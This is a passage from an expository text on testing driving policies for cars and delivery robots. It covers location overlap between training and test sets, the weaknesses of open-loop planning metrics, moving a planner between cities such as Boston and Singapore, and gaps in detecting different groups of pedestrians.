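Giving rare actions more weight in training can also improve a policy. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* weights each example by one divided by the density of the expert's action in the data, so rarer actions count more. The rarest action was accelerating after a light turned green, which a policy with the stopped-car problem fails to do. After training on eight routes in a simulated town, the weighted policy drove all ten test routes there without an infraction, whereas plain cloning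 had an average driving score of 81. The weighted policy also did significantly better than plain cloning in a town absent from the training data.

Weights clearly affected this network, despite the results with digits. One likely reason is that the weights in the digit experiments restored the natural proportions of the data, while these weights shifted the training data away from its natural proportions, towards frames the policy had to get right. The driving test was also closed-loop, so a single missed start could ruin a route. However, rarity is a poor guide to importance when the data comes from human operators. Unlike a scripted expert, an operator might jerk the joystick by accident, and this method would give that frame a very high weight.

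*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) instead gives extra weight to specified manoeuvres, mainly braking and setting off from rest. It multiplies their weight by up to 15, then rescales all the weights to average 1. If two examples in a batch of 100 have their weight multiplied by 15, their share of the total weight rises from 2 to 23 per cent, and each ordinary example's weight falls to 0.78.

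They combined this with training the model to recognise traffic lights and stop lines. In an open-loop test, the share of cases in which the planned path overshot the line at a red light fell from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent, but needless stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent. The weights may not have caused the extra stops, since the recognition training alone raised needless stops to 4.0 per cent. Over 1,000 red lights and 1,000 green ones, the combined model would overshoot five fewer times and stop needlessly seven more times. This is a net improvement if an overshoot does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a needless stop, which seems likely at most crossings.

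## Testing a policy in places it has not seen

The delivery company still has to find out whether its policy works in Oldtown. Setting aside a fifth of its recordings for testing is easy but won't reveal faults in how it collected the data, because it collected that fifth in the same way as the rest and the same faults are in both.

### How a test set inherits the faults of collection

Suppose the company shuffles its frames and sets aside a fifth at random for testing. At ten frames a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres between frames. Each test frame has two neighbours, and each neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of being in the training set. So 96 per cent of test frames have a near-copy in the training data, and a policy can do well on the test by memorising training frames. Setting aside whole trips avoids this, but the robots drive the same streets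 every day, so most of the test streets will still appear in the training data.

The makers of several public driving datasets split them by trip, which left many of the same locations in both the training and test data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) studied this problem in online mapping, in which a model draws nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings from the car's sensor data. In nuScenes, 79 per cent of validation samples and 86 per cent of test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. The researchers drew new splits within the same cities, with similar weather and times of day in each part but almost no shared locations, and retrained the models. On nuScenes, the score of one leading model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. On Argoverse 2, which covers more than three times the area, it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. Another model, trained on the original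 nuScenes split, had correctly drawn a road edge that none of its cameras could see.

The original split could also have misled a company into thinking that collecting more data on the same streets helps a lot. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames mostly helped the model memorise streets. Suomela and colleagues similarly found that repeated passes along a pavement add little. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the two splits, so a leaky test can still be good enough for choosing between models.

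Planning benchmarks have the same fault. According to *Don't Test Where You Trained*, 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within four metres of a training scene, and this overlap inflated the score of every sensor-based model tested. In one Las Vegas scene, a planner predicted a road that its camera could not see but that cars had driven past in the training data. The paper's new split cuts the overlap to 0.2 per cent while keeping all four cities and rare features such as roundabouts in every part. The published results for the selection methods MOSAIC and PAD come from NAVSIM's standard test scenes, so familiar streets probably raised those scores too.

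Keeping training and test streets separate does not help if a trigger selected the test clips. Nine in ten clips from the scooter trigger show upright scooters, although fallen ones block the pavement just as often. If the policy fails at 5 per cent of upright scooters and 50 per cent of fallen ones, its true failure rate is 27.5 per cent, but its failure rate on the trigger's clips is 9.5 per cent.

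### When driving straight ahead was enough

Much of the driving in nuScenes is simple and straight, and for years researchers judged planners on it with an open-loop test, which measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's over the next three seconds. Suppose a policy always plans to continue at its current speed, and the human does exactly this in 90 of 100 scenes. In the other ten, the human brakes at 2 m/s², so the policy is wrong by 1, 4 and 9 metres after one, two and three seconds, or 4.7 metres on average. Its average error over all 100 scenes is only 0.47 metres, even though it ignores the road and fails every time it needs to brake.

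AD-MLP is a real example. It is a small network that receives the car's own motion and past path but no camera images, and it matched much more elaborate planners. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) concluded that the car's own motion dominates this kind of test, and gave the imbalance of nuScenes as one of the reasons. Results in Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, compare AD-MLP with PARA-Drive, a planner that uses cameras and does not receive the car's motion:

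| Planner | Error, all scenes | Collisions, all scenes | Error, turns | Collisions, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA-Drive | 0.66 m | 0.26% | 1.08 m | 0.24% |
| AD-MLP | 0.66 m | 0.28% | 1.13 m | 1.40% |

The two planners' overall scores are practically the same, but on the 689 samples in which the car has to turn, about a ninth of the validation set, AD-MLP has nearly six times as many collisions as the other. The difference is only about eight samples, though one would expect a planner that cannot see to collide more. Even on turns, the two planners have nearly the same distance error.

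Closed-loop tests show AD-MLP's weakness much more clearly. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP had a driving score of 18 out of 100 on Bench2Drive and completed no routes successfully, while the paper's own model scored 87 and succeeded on 72 per cent of routes. The car's recent motion, like the brake light on the dashboard, is a good guide to the next action only while a human is driving.

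Researchers now rely more on NAVSIM and on closed-loop simulators. For example, *DriveZero* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score and then a zero-shot test in HUGSIM, a simulator rebuilt from recordings in four datasets. These tests also have gaps. Bench2Drive uses a simulated town that the models have already seen in training. *Driving on Memory* (2026) found that a planner without cameras scored 32.2 per cent on the nuScenes part of HUGSIM, not far below the 36.4 per cent of a similar planner with cameras. The 87 scenarios in that part come from only 12 routes, most of them straight, so the old imbalance remains in the closed-loop test. In another closed-loop simulator, the planner with cameras led by much more.

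### A procedure for the delivery company

The company can avoid most of these faults if it plans the test before it collects the training data:

1. Set aside places, and keep every training recording out of them.
2. In those places, collect a random sample of ordinary trips and a separate sample of rare situations, without using the training triggers to find them.
3. Let the policy drive.
4. Train several policies on the same data with different random seeds, and test them all.
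5. Report the results separately for each district, kind of situation and group of pedestrians, with the number of cases in each.

The studies of overlap use limits of four and five metres to count it, but those distances would be too small a gap between training and test streets, because a camera six metres away still sees the same shopfronts. The gap should be at least as long as the stretch of pavement the robot can see. It would also help to set aside some Newtown streets, one other district and one other town for testing. If the policy fails on the new Newtown streets, the move to Oldtown is not the main problem.

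The random sample is for estimating how often the robot fails on an ordinary day, and it needs to be large. If 300 random deliveries pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (a common rule of thumb puts the 95 per cent limit at $3/n$). The rare sample shows how the robot copes with a particular problem. If it fails at 20 per cent of parked scooters, and 3 per cent of deliveries meet one, scooters cause 0.6 per cent of deliveries to fail. Simply pooling the two samples would give a failure rate that doesn't match any real street.

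A closed-loop simulator also needs other road users, and if these are copies of the policy being tested, the results may overstate how well it drives among others. To check, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* paired policies from five separate training runs with one another, and they succeeded as often as they did with their own copies. All five had started from the same cloned policy, though, so they could still share a habit that would confuse a human driver. Picking the best of many versions of a policy on one test set also tends to overstate its performance, so the researchers retested their chosen versions on 800 new scenes and found similar success rates.

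When the company compares districts, it should include a human operator's score in each. In the same study, recorded human driving scored 0.858 for realism in Singapore and 0.831 in Boston, so a policy with equal scores in the two cities would be closer to human driving in Boston. An average over places can also hide a poor result in one of them. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, reports the error separately for 17 cities, so readers can see that its extra training data helped in every city.

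To find out why a policy fails, the delivery company can change one thing at a time. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this in a simulated test of 200 routes, built because existing closed-loop benchmarks typically reuse situations from training. It pairs routes so that researchers can measure the effect of a change in appearance, road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and it uses a program with full knowledge of the scene to check that each new situation is solvable. The company could lay grey matting over 50 metres of Newtown's red cycle lane. If the robot drives well beside the uncovered lane but wanders beside the matting, it has been using the lane to steer.

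### From Boston to Singapore

Cars offer the best evidence of what happens when a policy moves to a new city. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained the planner SparseDrive on only the Boston part of nuScenes, then tested it open-loop in Boston and in three districts of Singapore:

| Test area | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
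|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The distance error roughly doubled in all three districts. The collision rate seems to have risen up to fifty-fold, but that ratio means little because one more collision in Boston could have halved it. If the Boston test used the usual validation set of about 3,300 samples, its collision rate of 0.01 per cent is equivalent to a third of one sample. A fraction is possible because the rate averages the results at one, two and three seconds.

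The same study shows how unstable such small rates are. On a selection of Singapore scenes in which road users interacted a lot, the planner had a collision rate of 1.15 per cent with normal images, 0.51 per cent with artificial fog and 0.19 per cent with altered brightness. Degrading the images is unlikely to have made the planner safer. The selection was less than 5 per cent of the Singapore test data, so a few samples probably account for the differences. The distance error on the normal images was 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts as a whole, which is another sign that distance from the human path is a poor measure of safety.

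The Boston score also has the overlap problem. Most validation samples in nuScenes are within a few metres of a training sample, so the table compares familiar streets in Boston with unfamiliar streets in Singapore. Some of the decline might also have appeared on new streets in Boston. In the mapping study, MapTRv2 lost 46.5 points on new streets in the same cities. Its score was about five points lower still, at 21.4, when the researchers held out whole districts of Singapore. Planning probably depends less than mapping on remembering the exact shape of a street, but the cross-city figures don't show how much less.

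Yasarla and colleagues tested the move in both directions, using a small version of SparseDrive:

| Training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| First city only | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 1.01 m, 0.24% |
| First city only, with RoCA | 0.79 m, 0.15% | 0.89 m, 0.16% |
| Then fine-tuned in the second city | 0.54 m, 0.11% | 0.67 m, 0.12% |
| Then fine-tuned in the second city, with RoCA | 0.49 m, 0.10% | 0.51 m, 0.10% |

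RoCA keeps a library of typical driving scenes, each linked to a path that a human drove. It predicts a path for a new scene from the most similar entries, and trains the planner to match both that prediction and the recorded driver's path. Without any data from the second city, RoCA closed about a third of the gap in distance error between the zero-shot planner and the one fine-tuned there. Fine-tuning on local data helped more, though its benefit is probably somewhat exaggerated because that data included most of the test streets.

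RoCA also estimates how unfamiliar a scene $e$ is, compared with the library $B$:

$$\sigma^2=\kappa(e,e)-\kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B,B)^{-1}\,\kappa(e,B)^{\top}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two scenes and equals 1 for identical ones. (The full version adds a small constant for noise.) With a single scene in the library, a new scene with a similarity of 0.9 gets $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and one with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99. Yasarla and colleagues used this to choose 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the second city's data for fine-tuning. In all 12 comparisons, the chosen samples gave lower errors and fewer collisions than random ones. Uncertainty selection did much worse than chance in the MOSAIC comparison, but that rule looked for scenes in which the planner could not decide between paths. RoCA's measure depends only on how different a scene is from those in the library, so it is closer to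 the diversity and rarity rules that worked well elsewhere.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a random five per cent of the Singapore training data, about five minutes of driving, reduced the distance error only from 0.90 to 0.89 metres and slightly increased collisions. In the other direction, a similar amount of Boston data cut the error from 1.01 to 0.77 metres. The result in one direction therefore did not predict the result in the other. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) found a similar asymmetry between datasets. Agents trained on Waymo's more varied scenes left the road less often than agents trained on nuPlan, both in Waymo's scenes and in nuPlan's.

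The meaning of a "zero-shot" result also depends on what was new to the planner. *SV-WAM* (2026) uses the term for planners trained on NAVSIM and tested on nuScenes. The cameras and recordings were new to the planners, but both datasets cover Boston and Singapore. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tested planners on recordings from Germany. The small version of SparseDrive was on average 4.22 metres from the human path there and had a collision rate of 2.73 per cent. The car and cameras probably changed along with the country, since they usually differ between sources of recordings.

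### Appearance, road layout and side of the road

Singapore looks different from Boston, its roads are shaped differently, and its traffic drives on the left. Each difference calls for different data, and two studies help to separate them.

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the appearance of a scene. In its benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, models are trained on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested in Boston. Its generator redraws a Singapore scene in the style of Boston, using the positions of the scene's lanes and road users and descriptions of unlabelled Boston images. Models were pretrained on the generated images, then trained on the real ones. The segmentation score below, out of 100, measures how well a separate model labels the surroundings as seen from above.

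| Training data | Distance from human path | Collision rate | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.05 m | 0.44% | 43.5 |
| Singapore, plus images in Singapore style | 1.17 m | 0.44% | 46.1 |
| Singapore, plus images in Boston style | 0.98 m | 0.35% | 50.8 |
| Singapore and Boston | 0.87 m | 0.37% | 76.0 |

Adding Boston-style images closed about a third of the gap in distance error and less than a quarter of the gap in segmentation. Part of the segmentation gain came from having more images, since Singapore-style images helped too. Appearance therefore matters, but making Singapore look like Boston left most of the gap. The rest should not all be attributed to road layout, because the generated images are imperfect and the model in the last row had more than twice as much real data. The collision rates are again too unstable to interpret, as the rate with Boston-style images was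 even lower, at 0.33 per cent, with only half of the real Singapore data.

The policies in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* use maps and the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so a change of appearance cannot affect them. The success rate of the policy trained in Boston still fell from 55.8 per cent in Boston to 42.3 per cent in Singapore. Mirroring the Singapore map, so that traffic drove on the right, raised it only to 44.0 per cent. The policy trained in Singapore fell from 55.5 per cent there to 36.7 per cent in Boston, and mirroring raised that to 38.2 per cent. With 800 test scenes per city, gains this small could be due to chance.

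Switching sides of the road causes some failures. In one Boston scene, a car using the Singapore policy kept left and hit an oncoming car head-on. But most of the decline must have other causes, such as Singapore's narrower lanes, which led the Boston policy to drive off the road. Practising on the target city's map also helped about as much for a move from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the same side, as for moves between Boston and Singapore.

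In Oldtown, the missing cycle lane changes the street's appearance, while the narrow pavements change its layout. The company could prepare the policy for the missing lane by varying the surface in its images, perhaps with a generator like CityGen. To prepare it for the pavements, the company needs recordings or simulated practice on narrow ones, and redrawing wide pavements in Oldtown's colours will not help.

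### New buildings

Indoor robots have a similar problem with new buildings. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows written directions such as "go past the sofa and stop at the stairs" through a simulated copy of a real building. Researchers usually report separate scores for buildings the agent trained in and buildings that are new to it, and for years agents scored much lower in the new buildings.

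*Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) investigates why agents that follow written directions perform worse in buildings they were not trained in. The researchers divided the buildings up in different ways and replaced parts of the agents' input. Neither the language of the directions nor the layout of the routes explained the gap in performance. The agents relied on low-level visual details of the training buildings, and the gap shrank when the researchers gave them more abstract information instead, such as which kinds of object were in view. Appearance may matter most here because these agents jump between fixed viewpoints and never have to steer through a narrow doorway.

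*Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) nearly closed the gap between familiar and new buildings by adding more than 1,200 buildings and 4.9 million computer-generated pairs of directions and routes. The agent succeeded on 80 per cent of the test routes in new buildings, and the gap fell to less than one percentage point, compared with eight for the best earlier method. As with the pavement robots of Suomela and colleagues, variety of place accounted for much of the improvement, although this study also increased the number of routes.

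### Testing with different pedestrians

A policy can also encounter kinds of people who were rare in its training data. The eight pedestrian detectors tested at King's College London missed children far more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the researchers' fuller account, also reports significant differences in detection between men and women at night, which a test in daylight alone could have missed. The results for skin tone are less certain because they are based on only 3,500 labels, compared with about 20,000 for age.

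The delivery company would find it hard to measure such gaps with a random sample. Suppose its robot misses 10 per cent of adults and 30 per cent of children. With 20 children in the test, the margin of error on the children's miss rate is about 20 percentage points, as large as the gap. With 200 children, it is about six points. But if only 2 per cent of Newtown's pedestrians are children, a random sample would need 10,000 pedestrians to include 200 children. Recording near schools, with the families' consent, and reporting the children's results separately would be more practical.

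The robot may miss more children than adults because children are smaller and parked cars hide them more easily, so the gap does not show that the training data contained too few children. The company could compare children with adults who are further away and appear the same height in the image. If the robot still misses more of the children, their size in the image does not fully explain the gap, and adding recordings of children becomes a more promising remedy. The company should also check how misses affect the robot's driving, because losing sight of a child for a tenth of a second may have no effect at 20 metres but could cause a collision at two metres.

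### What deployment can show

Robotaxi companies test their policies in new places every time they expand. Waymo added several American cities in 2026, which shows that a driving system can work in many places. It does not show that the policy generalises zero-shot, because Waymo collects data and tests in a city before opening there.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The training data may have contained too few school buses, the cars may have recognised the buses and applied the wrong rule, or a software update may have broken something that used to work. The number of incidents is not enough to tell which explanation is right, since a company that doubles its mileage should expect twice as many incidents even if its cars drive exactly as before.

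To attribute the failures to data collection, we would want to know how often the cars failed per stopped bus, and whether they failed more often in cities where Waymo had recorded fewer stopped buses. The best evidence would come from retraining the same model with more recordings of stopped buses, changing nothing else, and testing it on streets where none of those recordings were made.
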